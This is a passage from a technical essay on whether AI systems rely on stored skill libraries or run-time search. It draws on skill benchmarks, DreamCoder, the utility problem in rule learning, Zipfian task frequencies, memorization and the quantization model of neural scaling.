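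Strong models can partly compensate for not opening the skills they need. On 37 tasks, the share of needed skills that Claude Opus 4.6 opened fell from 81.3% to 30.9%, but its success rate fell only from 64.9% to 62.2%. A benchmark that reports only success rates would barely show that the agent was opening far fewer of the skills it needed.

With 10,000 added skills, the full list was too long for a model to read. Liu and colleagues compared two ways to make a shortlist at that size. The first, a pure heuristic, retrieved the five skills whose descriptions were most similar to the task and found 62% of the needed skills. In the second, a language model wrote several queries, retrieved candidates for each, and chose among them, which found 72%. Comparing candidates was less useful with only ten added skills, when plain retrieval found slightly more of the needed skills than the second method,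 partly because it always returned five.

Other experiments differ on the effect of library size. *Skill-Use* (2026) tested libraries of 1, 10, 20 and 30 skills and found that most of the decline came between one and ten, again mainly because agents used no skill. In *SkillOps* (2026), success with one retrieval method fell from 42.7% to 35.9% as the library grew from 200 to 2,000 skills, while success with another rose from 42.7% to 49.0%. Success with a language-model planner stayed between 51% and 54%. The selection method seems to matter at least as much as the library's size.

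### How often stored skills are useful again

Agents benefit from skills that people write for them. *SoK* (2026), an overview of agent skills, reports SkillsBench results in which Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 27.7% of tasks with skills, while the larger Claude Opus 4.5 solved 22.0% without them. When models wrote their own skills, they did 1.3 percentage points worse on average than with no skills. A library that improves only when people add to it doesn't keep pace with new tasks by itself.

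According to *SkillBuffBench* (2026), even for skills written by people, almost all the evidence comes from favourable tests, in which someone had already picked the right skill for the task. The benchmark is designed to compare how agents perform with no skill, with a hand-picked skill, and with a library from which they must choose.

A skill can also help with one task without being reusable. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) describes SkillFlow-Bench, which has 166 tasks in 20 families. The agent starts each family with an empty library, and the benchmark records how many skills the agent ends up with and how often it uses them. This comes close to measuring K(N) for each family, though a low count is good only if the agent also solves the tasks.

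*Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) examined reuse in two earlier systems reported to do better at mathematics through library learning. One of them, LEGO-Prover, writes formal proofs and stores lemmas, small proved results that could help with later proofs. Its language models produced more than 20,000 lemmas. In the published logs of successful proofs, only 1,233 of these appeared in the prompts for the final attempts, and exactly one appeared word for word in two solutions. Even when the researchers matched lemmas by name alone, none appeared in more than two solutions.

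The second system, TroVE, writes Python functions to solve word problems. In a new run on 3,201 test questions, it ended up with 15 functions of its own. It reused two of them, a perfect-square check and a prime-number check, in a total of three correct solutions.

Berlot-Attwell and colleagues then tested LEGO-Prover and TroVE without reuse. On 12 problems, a version of LEGO-Prover that could not share lemmas between problems solved only one fewer than the original. TroVE without reuse did better than the original on three of the four subjects tested. This version still generated 15 solutions to each question and chose the most common answer. The researchers attribute most of the gains to this kind of voting and, in LEGO-Prover, to retrying failed steps. Both methods generate candidates and select among them, so search probably contributed more than the library, even in systems built to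 show a library's value.

The tasks may partly explain the failure. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that the word problems in TroVE's test share little beyond what standard Python libraries already provide. If so, the model started with a useful library and had little else to reuse across problems. In a follow-up on LEGO-Prover, *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025), they call for comparisons that give systems with and without a library the same amount of computation.

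### Rules that cost more than they save

Researchers had met a related problem in the 1980s, when they built programs that solved problems by search and turned their experience into rules. PRODIGY, which Steven Minton helped develop, worked out why a choice had succeeded or failed and stored the explanation as a rule for similar choices. A stored rule has to be tested whenever it might apply, including the many times it doesn't. As *Acquiring effective search control rules* puts it, the cumulative benefits of the knowledge must outweigh the cumulative costs of testing whether it is applicable.

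Suppose a rule takes a millisecond to test, the program tests it 1,000 times per problem, and it saves ten seconds on one problem in 20. Testing takes one second per problem, but the rule saves only half a second on average, so the program is faster without it. This slowdown from testing rules became known as the *utility problem*.

Minton's solution was to measure how much time each rule saved and how much it used, and to discard rules that used more than they saved. In a *Book Review* of Minton's monograph, Zito-Wolf (1991) reports that PRODIGY typically kept only about 20% of its rules and became two to three times faster. Rules learned from failures tended to be more useful than those learned from successes, at least in the domains Minton tested.

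Even a handful of rules can slow a system down. Soar, a system that Allen Newell and others intended as a basis for general intelligence, solves problems by search and stores the results as rules called chunks. *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness* (Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom, 1990) reports how chunks affected Soar's speed on eight tasks. On a magic-square puzzle, five chunks cut the number of actions by a factor of 6.6, but each action took about 25 times longer, so Soar became four times slower. Soar slowed down overall on four of the eight tasks, though these were the only such cases among several dozen in the project's history.

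The delay came from individual rules that were hard to match. Tambe and colleagues give the example of a rule that applies when a path of two links connects one point to another. To test it, the program has to follow every link from the starting point, and then every link from each point it reaches. If each point had three onward links, a similar rule for paths of ten links could require checking 3¹⁰ = 59,049 paths. A heuristic is supposed to respond without comparing alternatives, but here the program had to search just to recognise the situation. Tambe and colleagues solved this by restricting what rules could express, to keep matching fast.

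A well-indexed library can grow very large without making each decision much slower. Robert Doorenbos improved the matching method so that it skipped many tests that could not succeed. In *Matching 100,000 Learned Rules* (1993), two systems learned more than 100,000 rules without slowing down significantly. With the further improvement in *Combining Left and Right Unlinking*, five out of seven systems did so.

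A neural network of fixed size does the same amount of computation per step however many skills training has stored in it, so a larger library can make its choices less accurate but not slower. An agent that stores its skills in files can become both less accurate and slower. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, 1,000 irrelevant skills quadrupled the text that the agent processed per run, from 485,000 tokens to 1.95 million. Selecting skills first brought the total back to 547,000, including the tokens used for selection.

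### Search that builds its own library

Zito-Wolf's review distinguishes two ways learning can reduce search. PRODIGY's rules narrow the options at each step, while a stored sequence of actions, or macro, reduces the number of steps. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) combined learned versions of both in a system that writes programs from a few examples of what they should do.

DreamCoder repeats three phases:

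- In the waking phase, it searches for programs that solve its training tasks.
- In the abstraction phase, it looks for pieces that these programs have in common and adds them to its library as new functions. It adds a function only if this shortens the library and the programs taken together.
- In the dreaming phase, it trains a neural network to predict which functions a task will need. The network practises on solved tasks and on random programs built from the library.

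On 109 tasks with lists of numbers, DreamCoder built about 20 functions, often from earlier ones. It learned to filter a list, used that to find the largest number, and then used that to find the nth largest. It could then sort a list by taking the largest number, the second largest and so on. The sorting program has five function calls, and DreamCoder found it in under ten minutes. Without the learned functions, the same program has 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that finding it by brute force would take more than 10⁷² years.

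A footnote in the paper explains the saving. The difficulty of the search is roughly

breadth^depth

where depth is the length of the program and breadth is the number of functions that are likely at each point. A library makes programs shorter but adds functions to choose from. The neural network reduces the number of likely functions again.

Suppose the language starts with ten functions and a sorting program takes 32 calls. There are 10³² possible programs of that length. If the library adds 20 functions and shortens the program to five calls, there are 30⁵, or about 24 million, possibilities. If the network can narrow the choice to five functions at each call, only 5⁵ = 3,125 remain. Specifying the sorting program then takes about 12 bits, compared with 25 with the library alone and 106 with the original ten functions.

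The same formula shows how a larger library can slow the search. Suppose another task takes five calls with or without the new functions. The number of possible programs rises from 10⁵ = 100,000 to 24 million as the library grows, so the search takes about 240 times longer unless the selector rules out the new functions. This is the utility problem again, and it explains why DreamCoder's compression requirement matters. A library that stored everything would keep adding choices at each step even when they didn't make programs shorter.

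On 108 text-editing problems, DreamCoder solved 3.7% within ten minutes before learning and 79.6% afterwards, and the average search time fell from 235 seconds to 40. Across several domains, it solved more new tasks than versions without library learning, versions without the neural network, and versions that stored whole solutions instead of looking for shared parts. In drawing pictures and building towers, it solved nearly all the new tasks, while none of the alternatives passed 60%.

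The tasks within each of DreamCoder's domains had a lot in common, which may be why it reused so much while LEGO-Prover and TroVE reused so little. DreamCoder also had an explicit step for finding common parts, which gradient descent lacks. Its results therefore show that a library and search can help each other, but not that an ordinary network would learn to combine them.

Skills and search compete for training in the budget model, but in DreamCoder they help each other. Search finds the solutions used to build the library, and the library helps search find harder solutions. A large library of reusable skills would therefore not be evidence that a model has stopped searching. After building its library, DreamCoder still had to search for every new program, which took 54 seconds on average.

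## Uneven task frequencies and the long tail of rare tasks

The budget model counts every task equally, but in practice a few tasks are very common and most are rare. DreamCoder searched for every new program, whereas a system that mostly handles familiar tasks would seldom need to. How much search can add to a library depends on how often the system encounters tasks the library doesn't cover.

### How much the common tasks cover

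In a *Zipfian distribution*, frequency falls as a power of rank. An item of rank r, where 1 is the most common, has a frequency proportional to

1/r^α

and the exponent α determines how steep the fall is. With an exponent of 0, all items are equally common. With an exponent of 1, the hundredth item appears a hundredth as often as the first, and with an exponent of 2, a ten-thousandth as often. Word frequencies in natural languages have an exponent of about 1, as Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) note in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*.

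Suppose there are a million tasks and the library covers the most common ones. The table gives the share of task occurrences that the library covers.

| Tasks covered | Exponent 0 | Exponent 0.5 | Exponent 1 | Exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.9% | 36% | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3% | 52% | 99.94% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 68% | 99.994% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 32% | 84% | 99.9995% |

Each figure is the sum of 1/r^α over the covered tasks, divided by the same sum over all one million tasks. For 1,000 covered tasks and α = 1, that is 7.49/14.39, or 52%.

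With an exponent of 1, making the library ten times larger always adds about 16 percentage points of coverage, so the last few points require a very large number of additional tasks. Reaching 99% coverage takes about 866,000 tasks, compared with about 60 when the exponent is 2.

If the library handles the tasks it covers as well as search would, search can help only when other tasks come up. That is at most 32% of all occasions for a library of 10,000 tasks and an exponent of 1, and at most 0.6% for 100 tasks and an exponent of 2. Combining heuristics lowers these limits further, because it lets the library handle some tasks it was never trained on. But the limits treat every occasion as equally important, and some rare tasks, such as handling an engine failure in flight, matter much more than most.

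### How fast new tasks turn up

The number of different tasks a system encounters also depends on the exponent. If a task has frequency p, the chance that it doesn't appear in n independent occasions is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np) when p is small. The expected number of different tasks encountered is therefore about the sum of 1 − e^(−np) over all tasks.

A task has almost certainly appeared by then if its frequency is well above 1/n, and almost certainly hasn't if its frequency is well below 1/n, so the number of different tasks seen is roughly the number with a frequency above 1/n. If the task of rank r has frequency c/r^α for some constant c, these are the tasks with a rank below (cn)^(1/α). The number of different tasks therefore grows as the square root of n when the exponent α is 2, and almost in proportion to n when α is 1, until the list of tasks starts to run out.

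| Occasions | Different tasks, exponent 1 | Chance the next is new | Different tasks, exponent 2 | Chance the next is new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,350 | 47% | 138 | 0.7% |
| 1 million | 217,000 | 15% | 1,380 | 0.07% |
| 100 million | 999,900 | under 0.001% | 13,800 | 0.007% |

Thane Ruthenis argues that agents need generality because they keep meeting new situations. This argument is much stronger with an exponent of 1 than with an exponent of 2. After a million occasions, the chance that the next one brings a new task is about one in seven with an exponent of 1 and about one in 1,400 with an exponent of 2.

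The growth rate also matters for the budget model. With f(x) = x², search used the whole training budget once N passed 2√P. If the exponent is 2 and the budget grows in proportion to the number of examples, N and this threshold grow equally fast, so more training doesn't by itself shift the balance towards search. With an exponent of 1, N grows faster than the threshold until there are no new tasks left.

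### What people ask an AI system to do

Anthropic measures how often people use its Claude models for different kinds of work by matching conversations to O\*NET, a US classification of the tasks in each occupation. In its September 2025 *Economic Index* report, the least-used 80% of task categories made up only 12.7% of use on Claude.ai, the company's consumer product, and 10.5% of use through the API, the interface that businesses build into their own software.

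*Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that by November 2025, people were using Claude.ai for over 3,000 different work tasks. The ten most common tasks accounted for 24% of conversations, and the most common, modifying software to correct errors, accounted for 6%. If frequencies were exactly proportional to 1/rank over 3,000 tasks, the top task would account for 12%, the top ten for 34%, and the bottom 80% for 19%. Claude.ai use is therefore less concentrated in the top tasks than this distribution implies, but its tail is also thinner.

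At face value, a library for the top fifth of categories would cover about 87% of conversations. But an O\*NET category is much broader than a task in the budget model, where each task calls for different behaviour. For example, "Modifying software to correct errors" includes every bug in every program. More recent figures use even broader categories. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) sorts conversations by what Claude produces, and finds that 17% produce explanations and 15% documents or reports. In a November 2026 study of research use, data analysis made up 33.7% of Claude sessions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). These categories are more like families of skills, and the data don't measure how much the tasks within a family have in common.

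The evidence on new tasks has the same problem. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that almost all the tasks in a February 2026 sample had appeared in earlier samples, although use of Claude.ai had become more varied and the top ten tasks' share of conversations had fallen to 19%. With a fixed list of categories and a million conversations per sample, almost all the categories would reappear even if no two conversations were alike. If each category's frequency were proportional to 1/rank, the rarest of 3,000 categories would still come up about 39 times in a million conversations. Anthropic's privacy filters also remove very small groups of conversations, so the rarest requests can't appear in the data.

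Usage also depends on what the system can do. Anthropic notes that debugging software is more common than negotiating circus contracts, but that people also may not use Claude for a task if it lacks the necessary reasoning ability or information. A system that handled rare tasks better might therefore receive more of them.

### Average loss and minimum performance

The exponent matters so much because training rewards success on common tasks more than on rare ones. The model of Hubinger and colleagues spreads tuning evenly over all N instances and maximises the minimum performance, whereas ordinary training minimises the average loss over the training examples, which weights each task by its frequency. With an exponent of 1, a library that covers only the 10,000 most common of a million tasks fails on 99% of the tasks but succeeds on 68% of task occurrences.

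The two goals can diverge widely when tasks have a threshold for success. Suppose that P = 10,000 and f(x) = x² in the budget model, as before, and that there are a million tasks with an exponent of 1. A task succeeds only if tuning and search together give it at least 120 bits of selection. Maximising the minimum puts the whole budget into search, which gives every task 100 bits, so they all fail.

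Maximising average success splits the budget differently. About 54 bits go to search, and the rest adds about 66 bits of tuning to each of the 107 most common tasks. The model then succeeds on 36.5% of occasions. Without search, the budget would cover 83 tasks and 34.8% of occasions, so search adds less than two percentage points.

However, if tasks needed only 90 bits, search could provide all 90 with 8,100 bits of training and would succeed on every task. Heuristics alone would cover 111 tasks and 37% of occasions. Uneven frequencies therefore favour the library only when search needs a lot of help from tuning to solve tasks, because training can then concentrate that help on the common tasks.

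Hubinger and colleagues note in a footnote that their basic argument, that good performance requires some minimum amount of optimization, also applies to average performance. That seems right, but dividing the budget by N assumes that every task needs the same amount of optimization, and a good average doesn't require that.

### How a network chooses among tasks

Real networks do appear to favour common tasks. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on a mixture of 32 regression tasks, which involve predicting numbers from other numbers. Each task depends on several features of the input, some more strongly than others. The network's width limits how many features it can represent, and all the tasks share this capacity.

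The researchers proved that the lowest average loss comes from keeping the features with the highest utility, where

utility = frequency of the task × strength of the feature

A wider network keeps the same features as a narrow one and adds the next ones in order. The added features include both weaker features of common tasks and the strongest features of rarer tasks.

For example, suppose the task of rank k has a frequency proportional to 1/k², and its jth feature has a strength proportional to 1/j². The feature's utility is then proportional to 1/(kj)², so the first feature of the tenth task is as useful as the tenth feature of the first task. A network with room for 32 features could represent the strongest feature of each of the 32 tasks. If every task has a long series of features, this would leave 39% of each task's signal unexplained. Average loss is lowest, however, when 11 or 12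 of the features go to the most common task. This leaves only 13% of the overall signal unexplained, but at least 20 tasks get no features. The rarest task gets its first feature only when the network has room for well over a hundred features.

In the experiments, the per-task losses closely followed this rule for several frequency exponents. Training ten times longer did not reduce the loss further. The smaller networks could represent any single task, so they failed on the rare tasks because of competition from the common ones.

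The tasks in this set-up share no features, just as the policies in the budget model are completely distinct. If they did, a shared feature's utilities would add up across tasks. Suppose a thousand tasks each make up a millionth of the training data, and all use one feature with equal strength. That feature has the same utility as a feature of equal strength in a single task that makes up a thousandth of the data. A skill can therefore be common even if every task that uses it is rare, which helps the library a good deal. This also helps search, since a general search procedure would be useful across many rare tasks. But a recipe for one particular task stays as rare as the task.

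### Forgetting between examples

Even a network with enough capacity must learn a rare task from examples that arrive far apart. Huang and colleagues tested the effect of these gaps by withholding a rare task for up to 1,280 training steps at a time, then presenting the missed examples in one batch to keep the total number of examples the same. Narrow networks learned some of the task from each batch but forgot it before the next, while wide networks retained enough to build on.

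Their explanation is that a task changes the network only to the extent that the network hasn't learned it yet. Once a wide network has nearly learned the common tasks, their updates are too weak to overwrite the rare task's features. A narrow network never finishes learning the common tasks, so their updates keep overwriting what it has just learned about the rare one. A rare feature lasts only if its utility exceeds that of the weakest common feature the network has kept.

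Huang and colleagues then trained OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, with examples of an invented task mixed in. They assigned each of 100 random words a hidden number from 0 to 99. One task was to say whether the first of two words had the smaller number. A typical example was "address analyze pony", where "pony" meant true. The other task was to add the two numbers and subtract 100 if the sum passed 99. Examples appeared from about 1,000 times per batch to once every ten batches.

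Larger models learned the tasks when examples appeared much less often than smaller models needed. They also did well on pairs of words they had not trained on, so they had learned the order of the words or the rule for adding them, not just memorized examples. Spacing the same number of examples further apart made the models learn less.

The researchers also looked at the neurons most involved in the comparison task. In a 20-million-parameter model, updates from ordinary text often happened to point along the direction that mattered for the task, with an average overlap of about 0.1 (1 is complete alignment). In a 1-billion-parameter model, the average overlap was practically zero.

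Training a larger model that can learn more of the rare tasks is therefore a way to handle them without search. The N in the budget model may also depend on model size, because a small network may learn almost nothing from most of its rare tasks. Huang and colleagues tested only two invented tasks in the language models, and none of the models was near the size of a current frontier system. They also didn't check whether the models were searching, so a larger model could have learned a better search procedure as well as more tasks without the experiments detecting it.

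### Rare facts and rare problems

The smaller models could not have solved the word tasks by search alone. The number assigned to a word such as "address" is arbitrary, so a model that hasn't learned it can't work it out. Once a model knows all 100 numbers, it can answer any of the 10,000 pairs with one rule. Each task therefore combines 100 facts with a problem that can be solved using them.

Most rare tasks require both facts and reasoning. The birthplace of an obscure poet is almost purely a fact, which the system must have stored or be able to look up. A system with a map can derive a route between two villages even if nobody has asked for it before. A doctor with an unusual case may have to reason carefully, but the reasoning is useless if the doctor doesn't know the disease exists.

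Rare facts use up storage and training in any system, whether it relies on heuristics or on search. They make K(N) grow, but they aren't a reason for training to favour search, any more than a longer list of towns would be. This lowers the limit on what search can add. If C is the library's coverage, d is the share of the remaining occasions on which the system could derive the answer from what it knows, and s is the success rate of search on those, the gain is at most

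(1 − C) × d × s

If a library covers 68% of task occasions, half of the rest are derivable, and search succeeds on 60% of those, then search adds 9.6% of occasions rather than the full remaining 32%. Nobody has measured the derivable share, d, for a realistic set of tasks. It would be high for mathematics and programming, where a few rules combine in very many ways, and low for general-knowledge quizzes.

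### Why memorizing one example can pay

Vitaly Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) that the long tail makes memorization necessary. He treats each class of data as a mixture of subgroups with very uneven frequencies. The class "bird", for instance, includes many species photographed from different angles, and some of these subgroups appear only once in the training data. In his definition, a learner memorizes an example's label if it predicts the label correctly after training on that example but probably wouldn't have otherwise.

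Whether a single example is worth memorizing depends on the size of its subgroup. If the subgroup makes up about 1/n of the data, where n is the number of training examples, a similar case may appear soon. If the subgroup is far rarer, memorizing the example is almost useless. A learner that has seen only one example can't tell which case applies, so the best policy is to memorize it either way.

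Feldman considers 50,000 subgroups with frequencies proportional to 1/rank and 50,000 training examples. About 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subgroups. A learner that doesn't fit them will be about 7 percentage points less accurate than the best possible learner. About 17% of new cases come from subgroups that don't appear in the training examples. If there are ten equally common classes, even the best learner can only guess the class of these cases, with a one-in-ten chance of being right, so its overall error rate is about 15%.

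As evidence, Feldman points to training methods that protect privacy by limiting how much any single example can affect the model. In one comparison on photographs of house numbers, such a method reached 82.7% accuracy, while ordinary training of the same model reached 92.8%. On handwritten digits, which vary less, the accuracies were closer, at 98% and 99.2%. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes a later proof of a similar result using information theory. According to the survey, it is unclear how far such results apply to more typical datasets.

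Feldman's theory concerns rare labels that the learner can't predict from the rest of the data. These are rare facts in the sense used above, and each needs its own entry in the library. Stored examples may still help with reuse, since *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that a model can combine rare items it has memorized. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, retaining rare examples allowed the larger networks to learn a general rule from them.

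### Reading the answer from the context

Rare items can also lead a network to learn a method that stores nothing about them. Chan and colleagues trained transformers to label handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each input contained eight labelled characters, followed by one more character to label. In most inputs, the last character also appeared among the eight. The network could answer either by remembering each character's label from training ("in-weights learning") or by finding the matching character in the input and copying its label ("in-context learning"). The researchers tested for in-context learning with pairs of new characters, to which they randomly assigned two of the existing labels, and for in-weights learning with familiar characters that did not appear among the eight.

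They also varied the number of characters, which few relevant studies have done. As the number rose from 100 to 1,600 to 12,800, the networks relied more on the context and less on memory. Networks trained on 1,600 characters were much slower to memorize them even with the same number of exposures per character, so less frequent exposure does not fully explain the shift. Greater diversity therefore favoured a run-time method over stored answers, as Hubinger and colleagues would predict.

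The characters in those experiments were all equally common. When Chan and colleagues made the 12,800 characters follow a Zipfian distribution, the result depended on the exponent:

- With an exponent of 0, the networks learned to use the context but memorized nothing.
- With an exponent of 1, they did both well. They memorized the ten most common characters and used the context for new ones.
- With an exponent of 3, in-context learning largely disappeared. The three most common characters made up 97% of the data, so the network had little reason to learn anything else.

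Chan's networks did not memorize the rare characters at any exponent. This differs from Feldman's account, in which the best learner memorizes even single examples, but these networks could usually find the answer in the input instead.

The run-time method the networks learned is much simpler than search as Hubinger and colleagues describe it. The network only has to match a character against eight others and copy a label, and the method fails if the label isn't there. It is better described as one general skill that works for any character. Diversity led networks to learn this method only when characters tended to recur within an input. Otherwise, the context rarely contained the answer, and the networks didn't learn to use it. Recurrent networks of the same size didn't learn to use the context even when it contained the answer.

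In some of the experiments, the networks used the context early in training but came to rely on memory. Later studies of small models, which Huang and colleagues discuss, also found that in-context learning can be temporary. A network that sees the same items often enough may therefore replace a run-time method with stored answers, even though the method still works.

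## Models that explain neural scaling by separate skills

As developers make networks larger or train them on more data, the average loss falls along a smooth curve. The curve is close to a power law, so each doubling in size removes about the same percentage of the remaining reducible loss. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a growing library of skills explains these *scaling laws*. In this theory, a network learns separate skills one after another, starting with the most common, and the loss curve looks smooth because it averages over many small drops.

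They call each skill a *quantum* (plural *quanta*), meaning an indivisible module that might retrieve a fact, carry out an algorithm or do some other basic job. The theory makes three assumptions:

- A network either has a quantum or lacks it, and its performance depends only on which quanta it has.
- Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first.
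- The frequencies at which quanta are useful follow a power law.

### From skill frequencies to exponents

Rank the quanta from most to least common, and let p_k be the chance that the quantum of rank k helps with a random example. The model sets

p_k ∝ 1/k^(1+a)

where a is above zero. This is a Zipfian distribution with an exponent of 1 + a. The simplest version also assumes that each example depends on at most one quantum, and that learning a quantum lowers the loss by the same amount on every example that uses it.

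Suppose a network has learned the n most common quanta. Its excess loss, the part that more quanta could remove, comes from examples that need one of the others. The excess loss is therefore proportional to the sum of p_k over all ranks above n, which is close to an integral:

∫ₙ^∞ k^−(1+a) dk = n^−a / a

With n quanta, the excess loss is proportional to n^−a, so halving it takes 2^(1/a) times as many quanta. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study of language models found an exponent of about 0.34 for model size. If a is 0.34, halving the excess loss takes 2^2.94, or about 7.7, times as many quanta.

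The theory assumes that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters. The number of quanta then grows in proportion to the network's size, so the exponent for parameters is also a. Halving the excess loss therefore takes 7.7 times as many parameters.

Data has a smaller exponent because each further quantum is rarer. Suppose a network needs τ examples of a quantum to learn it. From D examples, it can then learn the quanta with a frequency above τ/D. Their number, n, grows as D^(1/(1+a)), just as the number of different tasks a system encounters grows with the number of occasions. Substituting this into n^−a gives an excess loss proportional to

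D^(−a/(1+a))

With a = 0.34, the data exponent is about 0.25, so halving the excess loss takes about 15 times as many examples. The network needs 7.7 times as many quanta, and the rarest is 15 times rarer than the rarest it had before.

Loss falls with training steps by the same exponent as with data if the time needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency. Michaud and colleagues also consider other assumptions about how much each quantum reduces loss. Under one of them, an untrained network does worse on rarer quanta, and the power law gains only a logarithmic correction.

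### Parity tasks with known frequencies

Michaud and colleagues built a data set from 500 parity tasks to check that separate skills can produce a smooth curve. Each input has 500 control bits followed by 100 random bits. Exactly one control bit is on, and it identifies the task. For each task, the answer is the parity of a particular three of the random bits, and the network isn't told which three. They made each task's frequency proportional to 1/rank^1.4, so a was 0.4, and trained networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons.

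On each task, the loss stayed flat for a while and then dropped. The drops came at different times, and the average loss over all tasks fell smoothly as a power law. Networks that were larger or trained on larger data sets learned more tasks, roughly in order of frequency.

The exponents matched the theory less well. The time to learn a task scaled as its frequency to the power −0.81 instead of −1, so a task 1,000 times rarer took about 270 times as long. The loss therefore fell faster with training steps than predicted, with an exponent of about 0.45 instead of 0.29. The data exponent was also too high when a was small, probably because the researchers measured the loss when it was lowest overall, before the network had learned every task it could. When they included tasks learned after that point, the number of tasks learned grew with data roughly as predicted.

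The experiment shows that the mechanism can work, but the researchers built the separate tasks and the power law into the data. The tasks also share no skills, as in the original budget model.

### Looking for quanta in language models

For ordinary text, Michaud and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open language models of different sizes, and recorded the loss on each of about 10 million tokens. Across the six smaller models, the average loss fell with an exponent of 0.083, while the largest did not fit the trend. This exponent is much lower than 0.34, but the Chinchilla fit, unlike this one, includes a constant for the loss that scaling can't remove, which raises the exponent. The choice of exponent greatly changes the implied size of the library. With a = 0.083, halving the excess loss would take about 4,200 times as many quanta.

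The loss dropped sharply from one model size to the next on some tokens, but fell gradually over several sizes on most. The researchers suggest that tokens with sharp drops depend on a single quantum and tokens with gradual ones depend on many, much as some inherited traits depend on one gene and others on hundreds. This makes the theory hard to refute, since it allows for both sharp and gradual curves. They acknowledge that there may be no separate units, and that the sharp drops might be noise, because they had only one training run at each size.

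They also tried to find quanta directly in the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million parameters outside its input and output layers. They took 10,000 tokens that the model predicted confidently and computed the gradient for each, which shows how changing each parameter would affect the loss on that token. If two tokens have similar gradients, the model probably uses the same parameters, and so perhaps the same skill, to predict both.

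Grouping tokens by the similarity of their gradients produced many coherent clusters. One contained tokens that continued a numbered sequence. In a second model, trained on children's stories, one cluster consisted of commas after phrases such as "A few moments later". However, the method puts each token in only one cluster, which conflicts with the researchers' view that most tokens depend on several quanta.

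If the clusters are quanta, their sizes should follow the theory's power law. The sizes fell with rank at an exponent of about 1.24, whereas the Pythia scaling curve implies 1.083. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the two values are compatible. But halving the excess loss takes 18 times as many quanta at an exponent of 1.24 and 4,200 times as many at 1.083, so the measurement barely constrains how fast the library has to grow. On the parity data, where the true exponent was 1.4, the same method gave about 1.1.

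### Seeds, definitions and exponents

In a January 2026 essay, Michaud lists several difficulties with the theory. One is that sudden transitions can depend on the random seed, which determines details such as a network's initial parameters. One network may then learn a skill that another of the same size does not, although in the theory size and data determine which skills a network learns. Another is that nobody has formally defined a quantum, which also makes K(N) hard to measure.

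Michaud also points to the scaling exponents. If the exponent for parameters is a, the theory predicts an exponent of a/(1+a) for data, which is always smaller. The original Chinchilla estimates fitted this well, at 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data. A later reanalysis found 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data, where the theory predicts only 0.26.

*Physics of Skill Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) revisits an earlier assumption by Michaud, a co-author, that a skill ten times rarer takes ten times as long to learn. That is reasonable for plain gradient descent, but developers usually train with adaptive methods such as Adam, which rescale the update to each parameter. When a network learned two parity tasks with Adam, one ten times rarer than the other, the rare task took only about twice as long.

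A simpler adaptive method, which uses only the sign of each parameter's gradient, helps explain this. At first the common task has the larger gradient and determines nearly all the signs. Once the network has learned that task, the task's gradient almost vanishes and the rare task determines the signs. The steps are as large as before, so the network then learns the rare task quickly. In the idealised "Domino model", the network learns skills one after another in this way, and each takes the same time. The number of skills learned is therefore proportional to the number of steps, which makes the exponent for steps equal to a, the exponent for parameters. This prediction of equal exponents is close to the reanalysed values.

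However, when the researchers trained networks on the parity tasks with several versions of Adam, the best-performing versions tended to give exponents between the two predictions. The Domino model also can't hold indefinitely, because the number of quanta that appear in D fresh examples grows only as D^(1/(1+a)). A network that learned quanta in proportion to D would eventually have to learn quanta that had never appeared in its data.

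Limits on data matter most when a developer has to train repeatedly on the same text. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters and 100 to 400 million tokens of text. The Chinchilla formula has separate terms for parameters and data, so extra data should lower the loss by the same amount for every model. In the experiments, extra data helped larger models more.

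A limited library would explain this, because a small model has no room for the additional skills. A formula based on this idea, in which a shortage of either parameters or data limits the benefit of the other, fitted the results better than the Chinchilla formula. This is some evidence that parameters and data limit the same thing, but it doesn't show that this thing comes in separate units.

### When one skill makes another easier

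The basic quantization model already includes one kind of reuse, because a quantum can help with any number of examples. The model therefore counts skills instead of tasks. But it leaves out composition. In the model, every quantum takes up the same space, and having one never makes another easier to learn.

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, extend the theory to skills that build on each other. They derive an approximate rule for which available quantum gradient descent learns next, namely the one with the highest

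priority = demand / conditional complexity

Demand is the share of examples that need the quantum. Conditional complexity measures how hard the quantum is to learn given the ones the network already has. For example, x⁸ may be hard for a network to learn directly but much easier once the network can square numbers, because squaring x three times gives x⁸.

Suppose 5% of examples need squaring, which has a complexity of 10, and 1% need x⁸, which has a complexity of 100 from scratch but 10 once the network can square. Squaring starts with a priority of 0.005 and x⁸ with 0.0001, so the network learns squaring first. The priority of x⁸ then rises to 0.001, and the network learns it in a tenth of the time it would have needed from scratch.

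The researchers tested how task frequencies affect this order in an experiment with parent and child tasks. A parent task asks for the parity of two secret bits. A child task combines the parent's answer with the parity of another two bits, using an operation that gives 0 only if both parities are 1. The network receives the bits, a label for the task and the correct answer, but nothing that links children to parents. It can therefore learn a child task either by building on the parent or directly from the bits.

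| How often the child task appears, relative to its parent | Cases in which the network learned the child first |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 0 of 96 |
| 2 times | 7 of 96 |
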